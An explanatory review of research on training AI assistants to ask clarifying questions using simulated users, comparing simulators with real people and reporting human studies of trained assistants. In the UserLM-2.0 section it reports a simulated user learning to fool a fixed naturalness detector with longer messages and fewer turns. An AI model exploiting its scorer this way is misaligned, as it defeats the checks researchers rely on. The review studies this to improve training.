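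To isolate the choice itself, Zhang and colleagues had the same model ask equally often but on randomly selected requests. With Llama 2, the F1 score fell from 24.3 to 23.4, and with Gemma from 24.6 to 23.6. Knowing when to ask was therefore worth about one point. (For Llama 3, the paper gives two different scores for the trained model, 29.1 and 25.1, so the comparison is unclear.)

They also measured how often the assistant made the right decision about answering directly. Answering directly counted as right if people had marked the question as unambiguous and the answer was correct.

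| Right decisions about answering directly | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice at the same rate | 55.4% | 55.6% | 60.0% |
| Trained choice | 61.9% | 59.2% | 64.1% |

These percentages are meaningful only when compared with the random ones. About 40% of the test questions were unambiguous, and the models answered only a quarter to a third of those correctly without asking first. Answering directly was therefore the right decision for roughly one question in ten, so an assistant that always asked would score about 90% on this measure.

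With Llama 2, the assistant's decisions about when to ask agreed with the human labels of ambiguity in 53.7% of cases, barely more than the 52.1% for random choice. A separate model trained to predict whether a question needed clarification agreed with the labels 59.0% of the time. Yet when that model decided when to ask, the F1 score (23.9) and the share of correct decisions about answering directly (57.7%) were both slightly lower.

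This can happen because the labels record whether a question has several possible answers, not whether asking would help this particular model. Asking about an ambiguous question doesn't help a model that can't use the user's reply, but asking can help a model that is unsure about something people find clear.

The labels are also debatable. Annotators marked "When did the Soviet Union test its first atomic bomb?" as ambiguous because the answer could be 29 August 1949 or 7:00 a.m. Almost everyone who asks this wants the date, so $p$ from the pasta example is close to 1 and the assistant should just answer.

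### From coding to reading questions

A model's asking habits may carry over to tasks it wasn't trained on. Wu and colleagues tested the version of CollabLLM they had trained on coding conversations, without further training, on Abg-CoQA, a collection of questions about short texts. People have labelled each question as ambiguous or clear.

| | Asks when ambiguous | Answers directly when clear | Average of the two |
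|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 95.6% | 55.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 16.3% | 90.4% | 53.3% |
| CollabLLM | 52.8% | 72.3% | 62.6% |

Training more than tripled the rate of asking on ambiguous questions, but it also almost tripled the rate on clear ones, from 9.6% to 27.7%. The average in the last column gives both kinds of question equal weight, but only 22% of the questions in Li and colleagues' version of the collection are ambiguous. With that mix, training would lower the share of correct decisions from 74% to 68%.

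Whether the extra questions help overall depends on how much a useful question gains and a needless one loses. In the pasta example, these values are 0.4 and 0.1. With those values, CollabLLM's extra questions would help overall if more than about 11% of all questions put to the assistant were ambiguous. The test doesn't establish the real values, because it recorded only whether the assistant asked a question, not whether the question was useful.

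One plausible reason for the needless questions is that requests in the coding conversations often left something out, so asking usually helped. The reward penalized long conversations, but a short question adds little to that penalty. Wu and colleagues didn't train a second version on a mixture of vague and complete requests, so this explanation remains a guess.

### Patient and impatient users

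Pranav M R and colleagues varied the simulated user's patience by training two image assistants from Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, one with a patient user and the other with an impatient user. Neither assistant had information about how many details were missing from a request or when the user would stop.

In both training runs, the assistant had to keep asking until it had asked one question for each hidden detail or the user stopped, so it never practised deciding when to stop. Its reward was the share of hidden details recovered, with no penalty for questions. For each image, the program compared 32 conversations in which the user was equally patient, so the assistant gained nothing from getting a more patient user.

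The test used the same 78 images as the audit of the simulated user, with an average of 8.6 hidden details per image. The researchers tested the two trained assistants and the untrained model with no questions, with one question per hidden detail, and with the model choosing when to stop, up to two questions per detail. They ran the two conditions that included questions once with patient users and once with impatient ones. The table shows the share of hidden details that each assistant recovered.

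| | Untrained | Trained with patient user | Trained with impatient user |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 15% | 14% | 18% |
| One question per detail, patient user | 28% | 78% | 76% |
| One question per detail, impatient user | 28% | 69% | 66% |
| Free choice, patient user | 12% | 70% | 63% |
| Free choice, impatient user | 13% | 62% | 58% |

The three assistants did about equally well when they asked no questions, so training hardly improved their guesses, and the improvement came from the conversations. The untrained model gained little from asking and rarely asked when it had the choice.

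When they were free to stop asking and the user was patient, both trained assistants asked fewer than one question per hidden detail, which Pranav M R and colleagues describe as under-asking. The assistant trained with the patient user asked about 1.9 fewer questions than there were details and recovered 8 percentage points less than when it had to ask them all. The one trained with the impatient user asked 4.8 fewer and recovered 13 points less.

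That is true if questions carry no penalty, as in the reward. But the skipped questions would have recovered only about 4.5 points each for the first assistant and 2.8 for the second. If the burden of answering a question is at least as great as the value of 5% of the missing details, both assistants were right to stop. A score that doesn't penalize questions can't show whether an assistant stopped too early.

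### Which questions come first?

The researchers expected that practice with an impatient user might teach the assistant to ask its most valuable questions first, since the user might not answer later ones. They didn't measure the order of the questions, and the recovery scores provide no evidence that the idea worked. Even with impatient users, the assistant trained for them scored slightly lower than the other one.

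The reward may be partly responsible, because it counted all hidden details equally. Asking about the horse and buggy on the caution sign earned no more than asking whether the birds sat apart. When Pranav M R and colleagues rescored the results by importance, average recovery rose by at most 1.4 points in any condition, so none of the assistants strongly favoured the important details. With an equal-weight reward, the best way to prepare for an impatient user is to learn to get several details from each answer. But in the audit, the assistant trained with the impatient user got fewer details from each answer than the other assistant did. It may also have had less useful practice, because its user left about a third of the questions unanswered.

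Limiting the number of questions also doesn't limit their length. With the same number of questions, the trained assistants' questions were 22 to 37 words longer than the untrained model's, and the simulated user's answers were 7 to 10 words longer. A penalty on words, like the one in CollabLLM's reward, would have counted that extra reading and writing.

The researchers then tested the untrained model and the assistant trained with the patient user on 76 people. In each of six rounds, a participant looked at a photograph and wrote a request for a similar image. The assistant then asked questions until the participant stopped or had answered 15. People answered 2.8 questions per round from the trained assistant and 4.9 from the untrained one. Conversations with the trained assistant contained more words (267 against 195), but the rounds took less time (440 seconds against 534). The similarity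 between the description and the reference text also improved about twice as much with the trained assistant (by 0.035 against 0.018, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match), and image similarity improved roughly twice as much too.

Training also changed how the assistant worded its questions. The untrained assistant asked more yes-or-no questions, such as whether a statue was meant to represent a Roman or Greek figure, while the trained one asked broader questions about what to include. That may be why people said more in each answer to the trained assistant and stopped sooner. Pranav M R and colleagues suspect that people stop once they feel they have said enough, but their impatient simulated user stopped at a random point, whatever the assistant had asked.

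## How do simulated users differ from real ones?

Stopping at random is only one way a simulated user can differ from a person. To find others, researchers can replace the simulated user with real people and keep everything else the same.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared simulated users with real ones on τ-bench, which tests customer-service assistants for an airline and an online shop. Each of its 165 tasks comes with written instructions for a customer, such as returning an air purifier, and a language model normally plays that customer. Zhou and colleagues gave the instructions to 451 people in the United States, with three people attempting each task, and then had 31 language models play the same customers. The assistant was GPT-5.2 in every conversation.

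### An index of likeness

They summarise the comparison in an index from 0 to 100, which is the plain average of six scores:

- **Style:** how long, polite and varied the customer's messages are.
- **Information:** how much the customer reveals per message, and how early.
- **Clarification:** how often the customer expresses doubt or certainty, asks questions or challenges the assistant.
- **Reaction to errors:** how often the customer uses emotional or accusing words or changes plan.
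- **Outcomes:** how closely the assistant's success rate matches its rate with people, on easy and hard tasks.
- **Ratings:** how closely the model's ratings of a conversation match people's.

The first four scores are averages of simple counts. If a count is $M$ for the simulated users and $H$ for people, it earns

$$\frac{2\min(M, H)}{M + H} \times 100.$$

People used a polite expression in 15.3% of their messages, and GPT-4o used one in 49.0%. GPT-4o's politeness score is therefore 2 × 15.3 / (15.3 + 49.0) ≈ 0.48, or about 48 points.

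The table shows the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, and two others. The column for people compares the three groups of participants with one another.

| | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | UserLM-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 31.5 | 30.8 |
| Information | 97.9 | 86.6 | 84.4 | 50.8 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 74.6 | 56.8 |
| Reaction to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 72.4 | 80.0 |
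| Outcomes | 91.9 | 88.1 | 90.4 | 86.0 |
| Ratings | 97.4 | 74.3 | 73.7 | 67.4 |
| Index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 71.2 | 62.0 |

More capable models weren't reliably better at playing customers. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7, well below the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash at 74.7.

The index is a poor guide for choosing a simulator to train with because it weights all six scores equally. DeepSeek-V3.1 loses the most points on style, which is measured partly by how often messages contain a dash. How much the user reveals will affect an assistant that is learning to ask questions far more than dashes will.

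### Telling everything at once

Across all tasks, 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's when it simulated the user. In the air purifier task, for example, the assistant asked for the customer's name and postcode. The person typed "Daiki Johnson 80273" and needed eight messages to finish the conversation. GPT-4o replied in full sentences, later confirmed the item, the order number and the refund method in a single message, and finished in three messages.

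In ordinary chats too, simulated users reveal more of their intent in the first message than real users do. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, split users' intents into points and tracked when each came up. Real users' first messages covered 56% of the points on average, while those of two models prompted to play users covered 70% to 77%.

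An assistant that practises with these simulated users has less to ask about, and it may learn to ask the wrong kind of question. Suppose a good recipe depends on four details worth 0.25 each, and every question subtracts 0.1 from the score. The assistant can ask one broad question, such as "What are you after?", or four specific ones.

| | Simulated user who reveals all four details | Person who mentions only one |
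|---|---|---|
| One broad question | 0.9 | 0.15 |
| Four specific questions | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Training with a talkative simulated user favours broad questions, which then do badly with terse real users. Simulated users' early disclosure has been measured, but this effect on the assistant is an inference. The effect won't hold for every task, since people in Pranav M R and colleagues' image test said more per answer when the questions were broader.

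### Endless patience

*Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) tested whether simulated users end conversations where real users did. The prompted models rarely ended them. On a scale from 0 to 100 that penalises both missed and premature endings, GPT-4o scored 1 and the best prompted model scored 15.

A simulated user who never gives up hides the downside of asking many questions. Suppose a recipe written without any questions scores 0.5, each answer adds 0.05, and there are ten useful questions. If the user always stays, asking all ten raises the score to 1. But if one in ten of the remaining users gives up at each question and gets nothing, only 35% are left after the tenth. The average score is then 0.35, which is worse than asking no questions. This too is an inference, but people in the image test usually stopped well before the maximum number of questions, so they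 clearly do have limits.

Simulated users are also slow to get annoyed. In one airline task, the assistant looked up the wrong booking, and the human user wrote "Wrong reservation" twice. GPT-4o, playing the same user, apologised and asked the assistant to add three bags to the booking, even though the assistant had just said it was for a different trip. GPT-4o changed plan in 19.1% of its messages, compared with 8.4% for people. These figures come from matching phrases such as "instead" in all messages, so not every match is a reaction to an error.

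An assistant could learn from this that mistakes are harmless. When users are evenly split by diet, a wrong recipe must lower the score by more than 0.2 for asking first to beat guessing and then correcting the mistake. If the simulated user isn't bothered by the wrong recipe and the scorer doesn't subtract anything for it, guessing scores higher. Zhou and colleagues didn't train an assistant, so they didn't test whether one would learn this.

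### How sure is the user?

Zhou and colleagues' counts give mixed support to their conclusion that simulated users lack genuine uncertainty. GPT-4o hedged in 14.6% of its messages, twice as often as people (7.3%). UserLM-8B, a model fine-tuned on real users' messages, hedged in 3.0%. It also used words like "definitely" in 10.6% of its messages, compared with 1.0% for people.

A simulated user can hedge without being undecided, though. GPT-4o wrote that it was crossing its fingers while following definite instructions. The people in the study also had definite instructions, so neither group had to work out what they wanted during the conversation. The study therefore probably understates how much simulated and real users differ in this respect. Someone with a real need may be more like the participant in Li and colleagues' interviews who ruled out .edu email addresses and then accepted one.

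If simulated users have fixed preferences, training does not reward an assistant for checking their answers. Suppose one in five people who ask for a spicy dish change their minds when they see the recipe. Writing the recipe straight away scores 0.8 on average. Showing two short options first carries a penalty of 0.1 but reveals which dish the person wants, so it scores 0.9. With a simulated user whose first answer is always right, the same strategies score 1 and 0.9, so training would teach the assistant to skip the options. This is again an inference, and to test it researchers would need users who are still making up their minds.

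### Objecting at the wrong moments

*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, November 2026) examines a different kind of disagreement, using 1,777 real WildChat conversations in which the user had stated a position and the assistant had either challenged or endorsed it. Language models wrote a simulated version of the user's next message, and another model judged whether each real or simulated message pushed back.

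Real users pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements, while the main simulator, OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, pushed back after 27.1% of each. Unlike people, the simulator objected as often when the assistant agreed with it as when the assistant challenged it. It also objected more often than people overall, so it doesn't seem to be simply too agreeable.

It reacted instead to whether the assistant was right, in the view of the same model that judged the replies.

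| Share of replies that push back | Real users | gpt-6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant challenges the user, correctly | 19% | 21% |
| Assistant challenges the user, incorrectly | 24% | 49% |
| Assistant endorses the user, correctly | 7% | 16% |
| Assistant endorses the user, incorrectly | 12% | 58% |

In one conversation, the user argued that, seen from outside, nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed. The real user then repeated the argument, whereas the simulated user explained why its own argument was wrong.

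The size of the gap depends on what counts as pushing back. After a challenge, gpt-6-luna often replied that the assistant had misread its request ("I meant ..."), and roughly half of these replies amounted to insisting. Counting that half as pushback reduces the gap between the simulator and people from 12 points to between 5 and 8, and counting all of them removes it. By contrast, the responses of Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 differed between challenges and endorsements about as much as people's do, though these models objected far too often, after up to half of all challenges.

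An assistant trained with gpt-6-luna as its simulated user could come to rely on users to catch its factual errors, even when they hold the same mistaken beliefs. It would also learn little about the friction that contradicting people causes. Both effects are inferences, because Huang measured only the simulators.

### Where simulated success misleads

If simulated customers are easier to serve than real ones, assistants should succeed more often with them. In Zhou and colleagues' study, GPT-5.2 completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Simulations using most of the general-purpose models overstated its success rate with people.

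Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that the error can go either way. They ran the shop tasks from τ-bench five times with GPT-4o as both assistant and customer, and sorted them into six levels by how many runs succeeded. They then gave three tasks from each level to people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. To measure the mismatch they used a calibration error,

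$$\sum_i w_i\, |s_i^{\text{people}} - s_i^{\text{simulated}}|,$$

where $s_i$ is the success rate at level $i$ and $w_i$ is the share of people's conversations at that level. For Americans it came to 15.1 percentage points. On the tasks where the simulated customer had never succeeded, 30.8% of people's attempts did. Where the simulated customer had succeeded 60% of the time, people managed 39.0%.

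Part of the first gap comes from how the tasks were chosen. A task with a true success rate of 20% fails five times in a row about a third of the time, so some tasks in the bottom level could probably be solved occasionally. This selection effect doesn't readily explain the gap at 60%, although each level has only three tasks.

The simulated customer also predicted some people's results better than others'. Among the Americans, White speakers of Standard American English succeeded in 50.6% of attempts, and the simulation's calibration error for them was 11.7. Black speakers of African American Vernacular English succeeded in 39.4%, with a calibration error of 20.3. The difference in success remained after adjusting for age, education and experience with AI. It was widest among people over 55, at 52.1% against 33.4%, but only 22 of the Black speakers were in that age group. Differences between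 countries were smaller and not statistically significant.

Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with real ones. They blamed the assistant alone for 49% and 24% of these failures, respectively, and the customer alone for 40% and 62%. Real customers misunderstand things or follow only part of their instructions, and a well-placed question could catch many of these mistakes. An assistant that trains with simulated customers gets less practice at catching them. It may also leave the asking to the user, since simulated customers asked questions in 18.8% of their messages and real ones in 9.8%.

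### A measured effect on the assistant

Suh and colleagues found direct evidence that an assistant adapts to the user it trains with. They trained one assistant with a role-playing simulator and another with a learned one, then paired each assistant with the other's simulator. Language model judges scored the conversations.

| Simulator in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained with role-playing simulator | Trained with learned simulator |
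|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Learned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |

When tested with the simulator it was trained with, the first assistant looks as good as the second. With the learned simulator, it loses a large part of its advantage over the untrained model. In a related comparison with a role-playing simulator whose opening messages came from real users, the gap grew as the conversations got longer. Suh and colleagues think that the role-playing simulator's tidy follow-ups left the assistant unprepared for harder ones. The experiment doesn't show which of the simulator's behaviors caused the problem, so it can't confirm the specific predictions about broad questions or questionnaires.

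### A user who also gives the marks

In most of the training methods described so far, one model plays the user and something else scores the conversation. If the simulated user also gives the reward, its errors affect both which conversations take place and which of them training reinforces. Errors in its behaviour and its ratings may well have a common cause. For example, a simulated user that stops following the instruction "you are vegetarian" won't object to a meat recipe or give it a lower score, whereas a separate scorer that reads the instruction would detect the mismatch.

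Language models also tend to rate assistants more generously than people do. When GPT-5.1 rated the human conversations from Zhou and colleagues' study, it scored the assistant's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than people did, on a scale with a two-point range, but it was slightly stricter about whether the task had succeeded.

If a simulated user rates every reply too high by the same amount, GRPO training isn't harmed, because GRPO subtracts the group's average rating. But overrating only the bad replies reduces the benefit of asking a question. If the simulated user gives the wrong recipe 0.8 instead of 0, a guess that is right half the time scores ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.8 = 0.9 on average, the same as asking first.

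*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated users trained to write a private rating of the assistant before each message. On 909 conversations that real users had rated, these ratings correlated with the users' own at 0.38 to 0.40, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for prompted models. A correlation of 0.40 is weak and leaves most of the variation in people's satisfaction unexplained.

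The ratings still worked as a reward. A small assistant trained on them met 41.4% of the requirements in a benchmark of real requests, up from 28.8%. Using a separate judge to provide the reward gave a similar result, 41.1%, but took more than twice the computation. One possible explanation is that random errors in the ratings average out over many conversations. Shared biases would remain, and this benchmark could miss them because another language model graded the replies. The benchmark also scored single replies, so it provides little evidence about how well the assistant asks clarifying questions.

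### Learning from real users' messages

Zhou and colleagues tried to make GPT-5-mini simulate users more realistically by instructing it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express doubt and show frustration. On 50 tasks, its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. It became less polite and disclosed less at the start, as intended, but it also showed less emotion than before. The share of its messages that hedged rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people.

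Naous, Laban and colleagues argue that assistant models make poor simulated users because developers trained them to be helpful. In one test, a model playing the user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant said it didn't know and asked the user for the answer. GPT-4o dropped the user's role and offered an answer 61% of the time, compared with 20% for the smaller GPT-4o mini.

Their alternative, UserLM-8B, was fine-tuned from a base model with no assistant training, using about 344,000 WildChat conversations. Given a one-line summary of the user's goal, it learned to predict the user's messages instead of the assistant's, and to output a marker where the real user had ended the conversation. It stopped acting as the user in 6% of the same tests, and scored 63.5 on ending conversations at the right time.

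On 65 mathematics and programming tasks, GPT-4o as the assistant scored 57.4% when UserLM-8B played the user, compared with 74.6% when another GPT-4o did. Naous and colleagues see the lower figure as more realistic, but no people attempted these tasks, so neither score can be compared with results from real users. UserLM-8B also added demands that weren't in its intent, such as a particular name for a function, in 43.8% of cases, compared with 1.1% for GPT-4o. Real users do that too, but if training scores the assistant against a fixed intent, it may get no credit for meeting such demands.

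On τ-bench, where the instructions are much more detailed, UserLM-8B resembled people less than most of the prompted models did. It put nearly twice as many order numbers and similar details in each message as people did, and it sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent.

### Natural or faithful?

UserLM-8B illustrates a trade-off between sounding like a real user and keeping to an assigned intent. A model trained to predict what users typically write will sound like them, but it drifts from the intent because the intent often calls for something untypical. A prompted model keeps to the intent but tends to recite it in neat, complete sentences. Two systems from autumn 2026 try to do both by adding reinforcement learning after fine-tuning.

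*TRACER* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses real conversations between customers and merchants' customer service on a mobile app, in which 51% of customers left their contact details. When models were prompted to play the customers, the share ranged from 6% to 80%. Fine-tuning on real conversations made the messages sound more human, but only 12% of these simulated customers left their details. TRACER then had the model practise whole conversations and rewarded it for ending up as willing as the real customer had been, and for getting there by a similar path. This raised the share to 50.5%.

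Annotators who saw a real conversation beside one simulated by TRACER picked out the real one 49.5% of the time, no better than chance. When general-purpose models simulated the customer, annotators were right more than 98% of the time, often because the customer gave too much information or was too cooperative. TRACER's customers can also become more or less willing as they talk, unlike a simulated user with a fixed line of text. But TRACER was trained with one fixed assistant, and the main tests also used a fixed assistant. An assistant in training keeps changing, and it may start asking questions that no real customer in the data had to answer.

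Gul and colleagues built UserLM-2.0 for general chat. The simulated user earns a reward for conveying every point of its intent, for ending the conversation only after doing so, and for fooling a detector meant to distinguish its messages from real ones. It gets no reward if it copies out the intent, repeats itself or starts acting as the assistant. They call a conversation valid if it avoids these faults, ends properly, conveys at least 80% of the intent and fools at least one of three detectors.

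| | Intent conveyed | Fools a detector | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol, prompted | 79.7% | 10.2% | 6.7% |
| UserLM-8B | 64.2% | 50.2% | 13.0% |
| UserLM-2.0, fine-tuning only | 76.0% | 68.2% | 27.8% |
| UserLM-2.0 | 88.0% | 71.8% | 46.2% |
| Real users | 96.0% | 100% | 80.2% |

A simulated user can learn to exploit its scorer, just as an assistant can. When the detector used to reward naturalness stayed fixed during training, the simulator learned within 75 steps to fool it by writing longer messages and taking fewer turns. Other detectors then caught it easily, and its pass rate was 11.3%, compared with 42.0% for a version trained with no reward for naturalness. Gul and colleagues therefore retrain the detector every 25 steps.

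Even so, part of the trade-off remains. The strictest of the three detectors, which specialises in one simulator at a time, gave UserLM-2.0's conversations an average probability of 9.4% of being real, down from 25.3% before reinforcement learning. The overall pass rate still rose, because a conversation passes if it fools any one detector. Long intents also remain difficult. When the intent had seven points to convey, 13% of UserLM-2.0's conversations were valid, compared with 82% of real ones.

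Rewarding the simulated user for conveying its whole intent also encourages it to bring up every point eventually, whether or not the assistant asks. Waiting might then work as well as asking, so the assistant might not learn to ask unless a disclosure rule makes the user withhold some information.

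## Do assistants trained on simulated users serve real people better?

An assistant can learn something useful from an unrealistic simulated user, so we can't tell how well it will serve people just from how simulated users differ from them. Two sizeable studies tested trained assistants with people, and their findings on role-playing simulators seem to conflict. One found that training with such a simulator made people more satisfied, while the other found that it made no difference and that only a learned simulator helped.

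### Writing with CollabLLM

Wu and colleagues recruited 201 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement. Each person picked a topic, made notes and had at least eight exchanges with an assistant. The assistant was either Llama-3.1-8B without further training, the same model prompted to ask questions, or CollabLLM, which was trained with look-ahead rewards. People didn't know which one they had. They rated it from 1 to 10 after every three exchanges, and at the end they rated the document and the whole interaction.

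| | Untrained | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Rated the document good or better | 88.5% | 91.4% |
| Rated the document very good | 39.3% | 56.9% |
| Found the interaction highly engaging | 42.6% | 63.8% |

People spent 10.4% less time with CollabLLM than with the untrained model, and 15.6% less than with the prompted one. Conversations averaged about 28 minutes, so the 10.4% reduction is roughly three minutes.

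The paper's headline result is a 17.6% increase in user satisfaction. This appears to be a rise of 17.6 percentage points, from 39.3% to 56.9%, in the share of people who rated their document very good, rather than a 17.6% rise in the average rating. The percentages fit groups of 61 and 58 people. With groups that small, the margin of error on the difference is about 18 points, so the true effect could be from roughly zero to 35 points. The 21-point lead in engagement is a little more certain.

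Ratings of the untrained model fell between the sixth and ninth turns, while ratings of the prompted model and the trained model, CollabLLM, rose. One person complained that the untrained model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything". Another said the prompted model "asked me the same questions over and over". A CollabLLM user also complained of having to repeat information, but others liked its questions because they raised things they hadn't considered.

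The instructions may have favoured an assistant that asks questions. Participants were told to share their notes gradually and to answer the assistant's questions, and the rating scale listed useful follow-up questions as a mark of a good assistant. Users normally hold back some details, but instructing them to do so gives the untrained model less information to work with.

### Four simulators, one training recipe

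Suh and colleagues varied the simulator and kept everything else the same. They built four simulated users from one 14-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct:

- **Basic role-player:** the model receives an intent and instructions to act as a user, and writes every message itself.
- **Role-player with real openings:** the first message comes from a real WildChat user, and the model writes the rest.
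- **Role-player with personalities:** this version also has real openings, and many of its conversations add a trait such as impatience or careless typing.
- **Learned simulator:** the conversation again starts with a real opening, but the model has been fine-tuned on what WildChat users wrote.

A copy of the much smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct was then trained with each simulator, using GRPO on about 100,000 conversations. The same two judges scored every conversation for helpfulness.

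In the test with people, 283 participants wrote the same three kinds of document as in the CollabLLM study. At each turn they saw replies from two anonymous assistants side by side, chose one and explained why. The conversation continued from the chosen reply for at least five turns. The test included the untrained assistant, the one trained with the basic role-player and the one trained with the learned simulator.

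| Comparison | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Basic role-player's assistant against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Learned simulator's assistant against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Learned simulator's assistant against basic role-player's | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Training with the basic role-player produced no measurable benefit for people. Participants often described the resulting assistant as thorough and polished but stiff, with too many bullet points. They found the assistant trained with the learned simulator more personal and more attentive to the conversation, though some thought it too wordy.

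The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning, because the learned simulator began with real opening messages while the basic role-player invented its own. The difference in openings may account for some of the preference.

### Openings, personalities and size

Suh and colleagues tested all four assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations kept out of training. The assistant reads each conversation and writes only the last reply. Three language models, none of which had been a judge in training, then check the reply against about eleven requirements. The last row of the table shows an assistant trained without any simulator, by writing single replies to real conversations and having the usual judges score each one.

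| Training partner | Requirements met | Win rate against untrained |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 51.1% | |
| Basic role-player | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| Role-player with real openings | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| Role-player with personalities | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Learned simulator | 61.5% | 68.4% |
| No simulator, single replies | 61.0% | 67.9% |

The assistant trained with the learned simulator scored 7.9 points higher than the one trained with the basic role-player. Real openings account for 3.0 of those points and fine-tuning for the other 4.9. Personalities added 1.1 points to the role-player with real openings, but the learned simulator didn't use them. If the same split held for people, fine-tuning would explain about three-fifths of the advantage people noticed. The four simulators ranked in the same order when Suh and colleagues repeated the training with a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant.

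The learned simulator helped most with creative writing, role play and editing, where the assistant trained with it met 10 to 13 points more of the requirements than the one trained with the basic role-player. The two assistants did not differ significantly in mathematics and coding. Suh and colleagues suggest that success on those tasks depends mainly on solving the problem and less on dealing with the user.

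Using a larger model as the role-player didn't produce a clearly better assistant. When the role-player with personalities ran on a newer 14-billion-parameter model, the trained assistant scored 57.5%, and with a 32-billion-parameter model it scored 59.2%. Neither score differed significantly from the 57.7% obtained with the original model. Assistants trained with learned simulators of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters scored 60.7%, 61.5% and 64.8%. Only the step to 32 billion was a clear improvement, but even the smallest learned simulator led to a higher score than the largest role-player. One possible reason is that a stronger role-playing model writes more fluently but no more like a real user, whereas a larger fine-tuned model predicts real users' messages more accurately.

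Role-playing simulators also do better in other benchmark studies than in the test with people. Naous and colleagues, who developed the simulated users that privately rate the assistant, trained the same small assistant with a prompted simulator, a fine-tuned one and one of their own. All three improved the assistant, and their own simulators gave the highest average score.

### Good with its partner, no better with people

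The basic role-player's assistant did improve on one measure, its score with the simulator it had trained with. Suh and colleagues tested every assistant with every simulator, including a second learned simulator, fine-tuned on different WildChat conversations, that none of the assistants had trained with. Scores run from 0 to 100.

| Simulator in the test | Untrained | Basic role-player | Real openings | Personalities | Learned | No simulator |
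|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 | 87.8 |
| Real openings | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 | 85.3 |
| Personalities | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 | 83.3 |
| Learned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 | 80.9 |
| Second learned | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 | 80.9 |

Each column is an assistant, labelled by how it trained. The learned simulator's assistant has the highest score in every row, including the rows for role-players it never practised with. The basic role-player's assistant gains 20 points over the untrained one with its own partner but only 12 with either learned simulator. (The rows differ in difficulty, so these gains are only roughly comparable.)

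Training reinforces whatever raises the assistant's score with the simulated user. Some of what it learns, such as answering the question the user asked, is useful to anyone, but the rest works only because of how the simulated user behaves. For example, a simulated user might respond to every long draft with a list of corrections. An assistant that relies on such lists will struggle when a person replies "not quite".

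Small mismatches also add up over a conversation. Suppose one in five real messages is of a kind the simulator never writes. A conversation with four follow-up messages then has only a 41% chance (0.8⁴) of containing no such messages. A bad reply from the assistant can also lead to more messages of kinds it hasn't practised with, which fits Suh and colleagues' finding that the gap between assistants widened in later turns.

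Robotics researchers have long dealt with the same problem by varying the simulated world, so that a robot can't depend on the details of any one simulation. Suh and colleagues cite a closer case, 2019 work by Carroll and others on the cooperative cooking game Overcooked. Agents that had practised only with each other developed private conventions and played badly with people, while practice with a model of human play helped.

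Suh and colleagues propose testing assistants across simulators as an affordable substitute for tests with people. Their test correctly predicted that people would prefer the assistant trained with the learned simulator to the one trained with the basic role-player. But it also predicted that the assistant trained with the basic role-player would comfortably beat the untrained one, and people saw no difference between those two. One likely reason is that the test used the same judges as training, so a habit those judges score highly raises an assistant's score with every simulator. The judges can't fully explain people's preferences, though, because both trained assistants learned from them and people saw an improvement in only one.

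The advantage with a familiar partner may not be stable. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) describes a small experiment in which customer-service assistants trained with either a 20-billion- or a 120-billion-parameter simulated user. After four passes through the training tasks, each assistant outscored the other when tested with the simulated user it had trained with, by 3.9 and 8.8 points. After eight passes, the pattern disappeared. Each assistant had only one training run, and the differences were within the normal variation between test runs.

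### Why do the two studies disagree?

The wording of the role-play instructions probably doesn't explain the difference in results, because Suh and colleagues took theirs from CollabLLM. In both studies, the instructions told the simulated user to be vague at first and let the assistant ask for clarification, but much else about the studies differed.

| | Wu and colleagues | Suh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
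| Assistant before training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-3B |
| Role-playing simulator | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-14B |
| What the simulated user knew | The task and a reference, such as a finished article | A short summary of the intent |
| Reward | Task success, brevity and interactivity | Helpfulness |
| Minimum length of test | 8 exchanges | 5 turns |
| What people compared | Nothing: each person rated one assistant | Two replies at every turn |
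| Untrained model with a prompt to ask | Included | Not included |

The reward is the most obvious candidate, since it determines what an assistant learns from the simulated conversations. CollabLLM's reward included a language model's rating of interactivity, which was highest for an assistant that asks all the relevant questions. An assistant can learn to be engaging from such a reward even if its simulated user is unrealistic. Suh and colleagues rewarded only helpfulness, so their assistants had to learn from the simulated user's reactions whether engaging with people helps.

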